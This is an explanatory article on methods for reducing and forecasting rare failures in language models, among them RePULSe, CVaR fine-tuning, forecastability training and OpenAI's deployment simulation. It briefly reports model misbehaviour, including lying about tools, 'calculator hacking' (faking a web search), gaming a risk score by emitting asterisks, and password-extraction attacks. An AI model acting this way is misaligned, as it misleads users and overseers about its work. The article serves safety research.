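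An input that the search can't produce adds nothing to the gradient, with or without the weights. Suppose that 100 kinds of prompt make the chat model fail, and that each adds one in 10 million to its failure rate, for a total of one in 100,000. The search finds 90 of them, and training fixes those. If the model has learned something general, it may now also handle the other ten. If it has only learned to recognise the 90, it still fails once in a million uses. Either way, the search now finds no failures, so the estimate is zero and further rounds change nothing. Attacking the model with a different search method might show which has happened, if the developer has kept that method out of training.

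Finding a bad prompt may not be enough either. According to Zhao and colleagues, adversarial training methods sample the model's replies to such prompts and keep the ones a filter marks as bad. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, these methods waste 999 samples for each useful one.

### A second model that writes the bad replies

Zhao and colleagues search for bad outputs instead of bad inputs. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, the proposal, to write the replies that the main model should avoid. Ideally, the proposal would draw replies from the target distribution

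σ(y | x) = p(y | x) · e^(−β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where p is the main model, β controls how strongly the target favours low rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The target therefore prefers bad replies that the main model is still fairly likely to give. Suppose β is 2, ordinary replies have a reward of 3, and a failure with a reward of −5 has a probability of one in 100,000. About 99% of draws from the target would then be failures.

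The main model's parameters move in the direction

average over p of (r − b) · ∇ ln p(y | x) − λ · average over σ of ∇ ln p(y | x).

The part before the minus sign is ordinary REINFORCE. The rest lowers the probability of replies from the target, with λ setting its strength. The average over σ turns out to equal the gradient of ln Z(x), and Z(x) is the average of e^(−β·r) over the main model's replies. RePULSe therefore maximises

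average reward − λ · ln Z(x).

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold reduction in failures counts about equally whether they start at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, as long as failures dominate Z. In the example, that stops being true at about one in 10 million, where ordinary replies contribute as much to Z as failures do. With a larger β, it would stay true for even rarer failures.

Each training step works as follows:

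1. The proposal, which can start as a copy of the main model, writes several replies to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and each reply gets a weight proportional to p · e^(−β·r) divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights for each prompt add up to one.
3. The weighted replies move the proposal closer to the target.
4. The main model writes its own replies to the same prompts.
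5. The main model's update combines REINFORCE on its own replies with a reduction in the probability of the proposal's weighted replies.

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal by minimising the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, which is large whenever the target contains replies that the proposal hardly ever generates. This should encourage the proposal to cover many kinds of failure. But it is trained only on its own replies, so a kind of failure that it never generates has no effect on training. In one version, the proposal could get stuck repeating a reply, because generating the same reply several times made that reply even more likely. The version they chose makes no update when all the replies to a prompt are identical.

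Another weakness is that the weights add up to one even if every reply is good. Given five good replies to a prompt, training still lowers the probability of some, mainly those with the lowest rewards. This may partly explain why a high λ reduced average performance in the experiments.

### Did the probability of bad replies really fall?

In the swear-word experiment, RePULSe kept lowering the probability of bad words after standard reinforcement learning had levelled off, and average reward was nearly the same. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, while the probability of bad words was measured using the word list, so the gain doesn't depend only on the score used in training. However, the test used the same prompt as training.

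The larger experiments used two chat models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct with replies of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with ones designed to cause harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with four alternatives:

- REINFORCE
- PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm
- REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards
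- RePULSe with the main model serving as its own proposal

RePULSe needs two sets of replies per step, so the alternatives got twice as many updates to make the comparison fair.

On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad replies, especially where that share was lowest. Training the proposal seems to matter, because a version that used the main model as its own proposal worked less well. That version is equivalent, on average, to changing the reward, so its weaker results suggest that the gain comes from better sampling.

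In these larger experiments, a bad reply was one whose reward fell below a fixed threshold, and the reward came from the same model that guided training. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading examples. Most replies below the thresholds were clearly bad, but they acknowledge that the thresholds miss some undesirable replies. They didn't report a check with a separate detector, so part of the measured improvement could come from bad replies that the reward model scores too highly.

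The RePULSe experiments also included attacks that played no part in training. For each of ten harmful prompts, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm searched for a string of ten tokens that would make the model comply. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 replies fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts, and the reward model used in training also judged the replies.

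The tests also involved failures that are common compared with the chat model's target. For SmolLM, Zhao and colleagues used 50,000 replies per training run. At a failure rate of one in a million, that many replies would contain an average of 0.05 failures. They warn that a well-trained model may produce too few bad replies for the proposal to learn from. RePULSe also did worse when training was far from finished, because the alternatives benefited from their extra updates. The developer has to guard the proposal, since it is a model trained to write harmful replies.

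### Training on the worst outcomes

Another approach still trains on the model's own replies, but only on the worst of them. CVaR formalizes this as the average over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. If 99 of 100 replies have a reward of 5 and one has a reward of −20, the average reward is 4.75, but CVaR is 2.5 for the worst 10% and −20 for the worst 1%.

For rewards R, CVaR can be written as

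CVaR_α = max over η of { η − (1/α) · average of max(η − R, 0) }.

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. In a batch of B replies, the gradient estimate is

(1/(αB)) · Σ (over replies with Rᵢ ≤ η) of (Rᵢ − η) · ∇ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Every factor Rᵢ − η is zero or negative, so training makes these replies less likely, with the strongest effect on the worst ones. Replies above the threshold don't affect training. With α = 1%, a batch of 1,000 replies contains about ten to learn from, but with α = 1 in 100,000, it would take about 100,000 replies to get one.

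A small α doesn't help if the score is only pass or fail. When a fraction q of replies fail and q is below α, the CVaR of the number of failures per reply is q/α. The developer would be minimising the flagged rate multiplied by a constant, still with too few failures to learn from. CVaR is useful when a graded score can distinguish near-failures from ordinary replies. Training on common mild problems may then also reduce rare severe ones, depending on how similar they are.

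Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2 in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Training only on the worst replies from the start would give the model few good examples, so they began with a model that had already learned from positive or non-toxic text. They used whole batches at first, then gradually dropped the best replies until only the worst fraction remained. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two were to continue toxic text in a non-toxic way. The table gives average scores on the hardest of 5,000 test prompts, and higher scores are better.

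| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains over ordinary RLHF are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because each method had only three runs and their scores varied widely. The risk-averse model also predicted good reviews slightly less well, which suggests a small loss of fluency. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J gave a similar improvement, from −1.51 to −1.11.

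"Hardest" here refers to the prompts, such as reviews that start very negative. The scores are averages over replies to those prompts, so they don't show how often an ordinary prompt leads to an extremely bad reply. Chaudhary and colleagues also used a large tail, keeping the worst 20% to 40% of each batch when they compared settings on film reviews. For their main results, they used one classifier per task, without checking against a separate detector or testing kinds of failure that were absent from training.

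### One model for several levels of caution

A developer using this method has to choose α before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes α as an input, so the developer can change α after training. A small network combines several sets of extra parameters in proportions that depend on α.

Liu and colleagues also learn the threshold η with a separate network instead of picking out the worst replies in each batch. For each reply, the network's update to η is proportional to

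1 − (1/α) · [1 if the reply's reward is at or below η, otherwise 0].

With α = 10%, a reply above the threshold moves it up by one unit, and a reply below moves it down by nine. These moves balance when 10% of replies are below the threshold. With α = 1 in 100,000, the threshold would rise slowly over tens of thousands of replies, then drop sharply when one fell below it. A learned threshold therefore makes optimisation smoother but doesn't remove the need for tail samples.

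The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on film reviews, toxic prompts and a set of harmful requests covering 19 categories. The table gives results for the harmful requests. The scores are measures of harm with the sign reversed, so higher is safer.

| Fraction of worst replies used in training | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
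| 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% improved results on the worst 20% by nearly three points compared with training on the worst 90%, without worsening the broader average. The adjustable model did about as well as models trained specifically for each tested fraction, which scored 8.58 and 9.21.

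These figures come from the cost model used in training, but Liu and colleagues also had Gemma 4, a language model that was not used in training, rate the replies for safety. On the harmful requests at α = 20%, the model trained specifically for that fraction beat the adjustable one in 56% of comparisons, although the cost model scored them almost equally. The adjustable model beat its other competitors, including the best of several fixed-risk models, which won 41.5% of comparisons against it.

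This is stronger evidence than the cost model alone could provide, but it mostly concerns whether one adjustable model can replace several. The comparisons with Gemma 4 didn't include the model trained on the worst 90%, so they don't confirm the large gain in the table, and they covered the same three tasks as training. No tested tail fraction was below 10%. Liu and colleagues note that human evaluation is still needed because training can exploit a learned score.

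### Limits on the average, the tail and the whole distribution

A developer may want the most helpful model that stays within a limit on harm. Let C be the harm score a learned cost model gives a reply, and ℓ the highest acceptable score. The table compares four possible constraints. In the second and third rows, ε is the permitted probability that C exceeds ℓ.

| Constraint | Condition | Guarantee if the true distribution satisfies it |
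|---|---|---|
| Average cost | average C ≤ ℓ | The average is acceptable, but rare costs can be extreme |
| CVaR | average of the worst fraction ε ≤ ℓ | C exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε |
| Cantelli | average + √(1/ε − 1) · standard deviation ≤ ℓ | C exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε |
| Stochastic dominance | every cost level is exceeded no more often than by a reference model | No part of the tail is worse than the reference model's |

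Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, but in the HC-RLHF experiments it didn't always keep that average within the limit. The other constraints give more protection against rare failures, but only those that the cost model detects.

If the cost is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other, all four constraints become limits on the flagged rate and provide no more information about rare failures than plain sampling does. Like CVaR training, they improve on plain sampling only if the cost is graded and rises before the model fails.

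#### Why a smaller tail is harder to estimate

A CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction ε of the replies in a batch, while the average uses all of them. With n replies, the CVaR estimate's error is therefore roughly the standard deviation within that tail divided by √(εn). In a batch of 100,000 replies, the worst 10% contains 10,000, and the error is about 1% of that standard deviation. The worst 0.1% contains 100, which gives an error of about 10%, and the worst 0.001% contains only one.

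Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose the Cantelli constraint as a remedy in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite average μ and standard deviation s:

Pr(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ s² / (s² + t²), for any t > 0.

Setting t = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the condition in the table. Tangri and Calliess argue that because μ and s are computed from the whole batch, the estimate stays stable at small ε, where CVaR and direct counts become unstable.

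However, the condition can be extremely strict. For ε = 1%, the average cost has to be about ten standard deviations below the limit, and for ε = one in a million, about 1,000. If costs were normally distributed, 2.3 and 4.8 standard deviations would be enough. Any model that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, but many safe models fail the Cantelli constraint.

Using the whole batch doesn't solve the problem of missing failures either. Suppose that ordinary replies have costs of about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that one reply in 100,000 has a cost of 100. A batch of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of missing the high-cost kind. If it does, the estimated condition for ε = one in a million is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11, so a limit of 11 appears safe. But the model exceeds that limit ten times as often as allowed. The true standard deviation is about 0.31,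 which would have ruled the model out, but nearly all of it comes from replies the batch doesn't contain.

Tangri and Calliess limit their stability claim to "dense cost regimes", where costs provide regular information. They measured how often costs exceeded the limit in three simulated control environments. Their method was the only one that reliably met the constraint in all three during training. They didn't test language models or a learned harm detector, so the results offer little evidence about failures that a detector misses.

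#### Comparing every part of the distribution

Comparing models by stochastic dominance avoids choosing a single tail fraction. If the new model exceeds each cost level no more often than the reference model, its average cost and its CVaR at every fraction are also no higher. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method called RAD on this comparison.

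Exact dominance is difficult to optimise, so RAD adds up improvements across quantiles. Let Q(u) be the cost that a fraction u of replies stays at or below. Training requires

∫ (from 0 to 1) max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity doesn't by itself prove dominance. It counts the quantiles where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse.

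Suppose the reference model's replies each have a cost of 1, except for one in 1,000 that has a cost of 10. A new model lowers the ordinary cost to 0.5 but raises the rare cost to 100. The total improvement is about 0.5, so the new model would pass with κ = 0.4 even though its rare cost is ten times higher. Its average cost also falls from about 1.01 to 0.60, so a limit on the average wouldn't reveal the problem.

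RAD can give more weight to the highest quantiles, which would help here because improvement in ordinary replies would count for less. But the quantiles have to be estimated from samples, and a batch of 1,000 replies contains hardly any information about failures that occur less than once in 1,000 replies, whatever the weighting.

Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF while remaining competitive in helpfulness. They trained on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and replies with safety labels. RAD also did better on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, which is evidence that the improvement carries over to requests from outside the training data. But this test measured the overall harmfulness of replies to harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether RAD reduces failures that occur once in a million ordinary uses.

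### Pessimism and ensembles of reward models

A failure that the reward model scores as harmless never reaches the tail, however carefully the developer defines it. Pessimism tries to limit the damage by using a cautious score, which is lower where the reward model may be wrong. One way to judge where that is likely is to train an ensemble of several reward models and see where they disagree. Training can then use the lowest of their scores, or

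average score − c · standard deviation of the scores,

where c sets the degree of caution. The formula resembles the Cantelli condition, but its standard deviation measures disagreement about a single reply instead of variation between replies.

The protection depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has an independent part with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.12. Averaging five models lowers it to 0.67, but adding more models can't lower it below 0.5. The shared part also causes no disagreement, so the cautious score doesn't penalise it. As training removes the replies the models disagree about, more of the remaining errors are ones that all the models make.

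Even a small weakness shared by all the models can greatly increase the number of rare failures they miss. If five models each miss 10% of failures independently, all five miss only one failure in 100,000. If none of them recognises a kind that makes up 1% of failures, all five miss at least one in 100, or 1,000 times as many. Using the lowest of the five scores also adds up the models' false alarms. If each model wrongly penalises 0.1% of good replies, together they could penalise nearly 0.5%, which is far more replies than there are real failures.

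The Anthropic experiment with hidden code flaws suggests that combining detectors can help. Its two monitors received different information, which probably made their mistakes less alike. But the reported success partly consisted of alerting one of those monitors, so it wasn't an independent check.

Reward models trained on the same kind of human ratings could share systematic errors, like the separately fitted models in the 2026 refugee simulation. Changing only the random seed is unlikely to make the models detect different failures.

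A strong KL penalty is a simpler form of pessimism because it penalizes any large departure from the original model, but it does little to stop rare failures. Cundy and Gleave measured the penalty's effect on lying separately from the lie detector's output, but only on new examples of the same kind of lie.

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can still help a developer decide which replies people should label. Retraining the models on those labels can correct errors that at least one model did not make. Finding errors that all the models share requires people to label a random sample of the replies on which the models agree, and for rare failures that sample has to be very large.

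## Can a model be trained so that its rare failures are easier to predict?

After training a model to fail less often, a developer still has to estimate how bad its remaining failures will be in use. The forecaster from Jones and colleagues extends a line through the highest risk scores in a small test, and its forecast can be far off when the test lacks a rare kind of input. Ordinary safety training may not help, because if it lowers every score in the same proportion, the riskiest inputs stay just as far from the line. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecaster fixed and train the model until its highest scores lie close to the line.

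### Using the forecast error as the loss

Training needs a large set of inputs with a risk score for each, and repeats these steps:

1. Split the inputs at random into a small fit set, which plays the part of the developer's test, and a large deployment set, which plays the part of actual use.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the fit set (ten in the main experiments) and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the deployment set.
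4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the difference, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

The loss is

Σ (over ranks j) wⱼ · (forecastⱼ − scoreⱼ)²,

where scoreⱼ is the j-th highest score in the deployment set. In a deployment set of 10,000 prompts, the highest score checks the forecast for 10,000 prompts, and the tenth highest checks the forecast for 1,000. The weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal influence.

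The loss penalises over-prediction and under-prediction equally. The method usually over-predicts, but this tendency is too variable to serve as a safety margin. An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, nevertheless describes it as favourable to safety.

The random splits matter because a model can overfit to a fixed one. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same split throughout, training raised the scores of the particular prompts in the fit set without changing those in the deployment set. Drawing a new split at every step prevents this, because each prompt is sometimes in the fit set and sometimes in the deployment set.

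### Better forecasts from a riskier model

Suppose the developer of the chat model splits 11,000 prompts into 1,000 for fitting and 10,000 for deployment. The fitted line predicts a failure probability of 0.2% for the riskiest deployment prompt, but that prompt is a jailbreak that works half the time. Training can close the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities by making the jailbreak less effective, or by making ordinary prompts riskier until the line predicts 50%.

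Schwarzer and Niekum saw the second outcome in a password game. The system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user prompts are attempts to extract it. The table shows average results on passwords not used in training. Errors are squared differences in orders of magnitude, and the probabilities are for the riskiest prompt.

| Split | Mask | Squared forecast error | Highest leak probability |
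|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 2.9 → 0.33 | 0.11 → over 0.5 |
| Fixed | Yes | 2.9 → 6.36 | 0.10 → 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| New at every step | Yes | 3.08 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The mask in the table is the main safeguard. It passes a score's gradient to the model only when doing so would lower the score. If the forecast for the jailbreak is too low, the mask lets training lower the jailbreak's score but not raise the scores of ordinary prompts to move the line. With a fixed split, the mask made the model much safer but the forecast worse, because the highest scores fell by different amounts for different passwords. The runs in the last row improved both safety and the forecast, but they also lasted four times as long, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new splits alone.

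The mask can't guarantee that no prompt becomes riskier, because all prompts share the same parameters. An update that lowers one prompt's score can raise another's.

### Results in the password game and a gridworld

The main password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. It used 33 passwords for training and held out 7. Each fit set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model, so a fit set usually contained none and a deployment set usually contained at least one.

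Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on average. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 57 before training and 1.8 after. Schwarzer and Niekum compared this training with direct risk minimisation, which trains the model to lower the leak probabilities, and with calibration, which corrects the forecasts using a formula fitted to the training passwords. Neither method, alone or combined with the other, reduced the error even 6-fold.

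Still, knowing a leak probability of 10⁻⁴¹ to within a factor of two is of little use to a developer. Direct risk minimisation lowered the highest leak probability about as far as forecastability training did. Its main disadvantage was that it damaged the model, which then answered at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 14 to 16 after forecastability training.

In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had traps. The risk score was the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected return fell short of the best possible. Forecastability training reduced the squared error 14-fold, and training the agent to maximise its return reduced it 15-fold. After calibration, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold respectively. Forecastability training also cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared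 with 2.6 for return maximisation. The two goals largely coincided, since an agent that learns to avoid traps produces fewer extreme scores that need to be forecast.

### Changing the model as little as possible

With the mask, training can keep lowering scores long after they have stopped mattering. It can also bring the highest scores closer together, which makes the forecast more accurate because there is less variation to predict. This is a real gain, but it requires a large change to the model, which is a problem for developers who may need earlier safety tests to remain valid.

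Schwarzer and Niekum's alternative, minimal-change training, replaces the mask with two constraints. The first penalises any rise in a score above its original value but allows a score that has fallen to return towards that value. The second keeps the spread of the highest scores close to what it would be if the original scores were moved onto a straight line.

In a harder version of the password game, minimal-change training reduced the squared error 4.4-fold, while the mask alone reduced it 185-fold. But most of the mask's advantage came from narrowing the spread of the scores. When the errors are adjusted for this change, the minimal-change model's error was still 3.5 times smaller than the original model's, while the masked model's was five times larger than the original's. Schwarzer and Niekum use this adjustment only as a diagnostic because other ways of adjusting for spread would give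 different values.

They also tried forecastability training on the toxic WildChat prompts, again scoring each prompt by how likely the reply is to begin with an offensive word. In the first runs, the models' replies collapsed, and most of the replies they sampled consisted of asterisks. These runs had seemed very successful because the squared error fell sharply, from 6.89 to 0.03 for a model with 4 billion parameters.

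The collapse happened because the penalty for changing the model didn't directly protect the token that the risk score measured. The penalty applied to the first token the model generated, which normally opens a section of reasoning before the reply. The risk score measured the first token of a reply without such reasoning. A model that begins every reply with asterisks almost never begins one with an offensive word, so this was an example of Goodhart's law. Direct risk minimisation caused the same collapse, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

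Later runs used minimal-change training and applied the penalty at the first token of the reply. Each test used 250 fit prompts to forecast the riskiest of 2,050 others. The squared error fell 3.2-fold overall, so a typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, was 44% smaller. Forecasts improved on 33 of the 40 held-out sets, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gain was much smaller than in the password game, but it is better evidence for practical use because the prompts are real and the models still work.

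### Checks that training never used

A model trained to reduce one forecaster's error might become easier to predict only with that forecaster. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tested five other forecasters on the harder password game. Two fitted the line to the top 5 or 20 scores, two made different assumptions about how rare each test score is, and one fitted a more flexible curve. Their squared errors fell by factors of 153 to 632 on the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

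All five forecasters use the same risk score, however, so they can't reveal a fault in it. The score covers only the first token of the reply, and a model could lower it by revealing the password a few words later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 continuations of up to 64 tokens from each version of the 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came after the first token. The forecastability-trained model and the model trained by direct risk minimisation leaked it in none of theirs.

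This is good evidence against widespread late leaks, but the continuations came from at most 2,016 prompts per version. Even if we treat those prompts as independent, the rule of three can't put the upper limit on the leak rate below about 0.15%.

### What the method needs

Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their first run with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the squared error only 1.44-fold, partly because the model leaked so often that there was little error to remove. After they strengthened the system prompt to make leaks rare again, three runs reduced the error 6-fold, 162-fold and 224-fold. Most of the tasks were synthetic, and the new tasks used for testing were always of the same kinds as the training tasks.

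The method can handle a mismatch between testing and deployment if the developer has examples of both. In one experiment, the fit sets contained only the mildest kind of password attack, and the deployment sets contained the other kinds. Training with the same mismatch still reduced the squared error about 59-fold. The simulated deployment sets would not include an attack that nobody anticipated.

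A more basic difficulty is that training requires scores for as many prompts as the forecast covers. To train the chat model for forecasts about a billion prompts, the developer would have to score about a billion prompts, and could then read off the highest score instead of forecasting it. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, such as forecasts for new groups of tasks that appear after release. That requires the improvement to carry over from the groups used in training to the new ones.

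### Evaluation-aware reinforcement learning

The idea of training a system to be easier to evaluate came from earlier work on agents. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, to maximise

J − β · E.

J is the policy's average return. An evaluator uses a few short trial runs to predict the return from different starting situations, and E is its average squared error. β sets how much accurate evaluation matters.

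If the evaluator stays fixed, a higher β can never increase the return. Let policy 1 be the best for β₁ and policy 2 the best for a larger β₂. Then

J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂ and J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so policy 2's evaluation error is no larger than policy 1's. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so policy 2's return is no higher than policy 1's. The same argument applies to any fixed forecaster, including the line, if J measures whatever else the developer wants from the model.

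Deshmukh and colleagues reduce this drawback by training the evaluator together with the policy. In three simulated robot tasks, returns were at least 99.9% of those from ordinary training. The evaluator's average error was 13.9 on a reaching task, compared with 35.3 for the best standard method. It was also lower on a running task (4.2 against 5.3), but slightly higher on the third task (16.5 against 15.8).

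These experiments measured average returns. Rare failures barely affect those averages, so an evaluator could ignore the failures with almost no penalty. Forecastability training instead applies the idea to the highest risk scores, and its fixed line is easier to inspect than a learned evaluator.

### Is a predictable model safer?

Some researchers value predictability for its own sake. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it a precondition for other goals in AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) summarises the argument that in high-stakes uses, predictability is worth more than unpredictable improvements in average performance.

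An accurate forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the developer does. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the failure probability of its riskiest prompt is certain to be below 5%. Candidate A's forecast is 1%, reliable to within a factor of 2, so the true probability is at most 2%. Candidate B's forecast is 0.5%, but it is reliable only to within a factor of 50, so the true probability could be as high as 25%. The developer should release A, even though B may well be safer.

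A model's failures can also become easier to predict while the model gets worse. This happened with the password model trained without a mask. It also happened in a version of the gridworld experiment that estimated each risk score from sampled episodes. With one episode per layout, training reduced the squared forecast error 6.5-fold, but the agent's average return on ordinary tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.16. With 16 episodes per layout, the error fell about 30-fold and the return rose to 0.91.

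Minimal-change training reduced the highest probability of an offensive opening on WildChat about 50-fold on average, but every held-out set contained some prompts that became riskier, by up to a factor of ten. Risk can rise or fall when forecast error shrinks, so a developer who mainly wants fewer failures has to measure failures separately from forecast error.

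## What do AI developers' own safety measurements show?

The most direct way to measure how often a new model will fail is to test it on real user messages. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for doing this before release. The new model answers messages from recent conversations, and after release OpenAI compares the forecast failure rates with the actual rates. In September 2026, the release of GPT-6 Astra started a dispute over whether training that lowers measured failure rates also prevents failures that nobody measured.

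### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add them to the list of categories.
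4. Have another language model, the grader, decide which replies belong in each category.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts after its release but before looking at the results. The table shows six categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

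| Category | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that calculator hacking would fall by 85%, and it tripled. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

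### Was it better than the alternatives?

OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether each category would become more or less common with a new model. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the prompts in 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

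The challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the challenging extremism prompts, so the evaluation couldn't show a difference between the models.

A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption. It did in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). The simulation beat the challenging prompts on average (p = 0.047), but that analysis includes a correction they made after seeing the results, so they don't count it as confirmation.

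Their score for a forecast p, when the grader flags K of N replies, was

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better, and common failures affect the score much more than rare ones. For extremism, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate, but this advantage affected the score only about one-seventieth as much as the simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well the method forecasts the rarest categories.

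### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations after release. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast / rate in use = (rate on old messages / rate on new messages) × (rate on new messages / rate in use).

The rates for old and new messages on the right-hand side both come from the simulation. The first factor shows the effect of using old messages, and the second shows how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected.

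Even a perfect forecast would only match the rate at which the grader flags replies. The same grader judges replies before and after release, so a failure it always misses is absent from both the predicted and the measured rate and doesn't make the forecast look wrong.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI couldn't use it to check the chat model's target of one in a million. A search of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming that the search finds anything that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. The search would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced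 it.

OpenAI has already used the simulations to guide changes to its models and decisions about releasing them, and it expects to use them more. This may make the simulations less accurate, because developers who keep adjusting a model until its simulated rates are low will tend to keep changes that work only in the simulation. Checking the rates after release would reveal such changes, but not new failures that the grader misses.

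### Simulating agents and their tools

Agents are harder to simulate. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, consult past tool responses and read from some network services.

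To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

This is a good result, but it depends on how perceptive the judge is. When OpenAI later tested Astra the same way with a newer model as the judge, the simulated version won only 42.6% of the time. The record of the original conversation also helps less when the new model departs from it. New kinds of failure are likely to involve such departures, so the simulation may be least realistic in the cases where the developer most needs it.

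### Public prompts instead of private conversations

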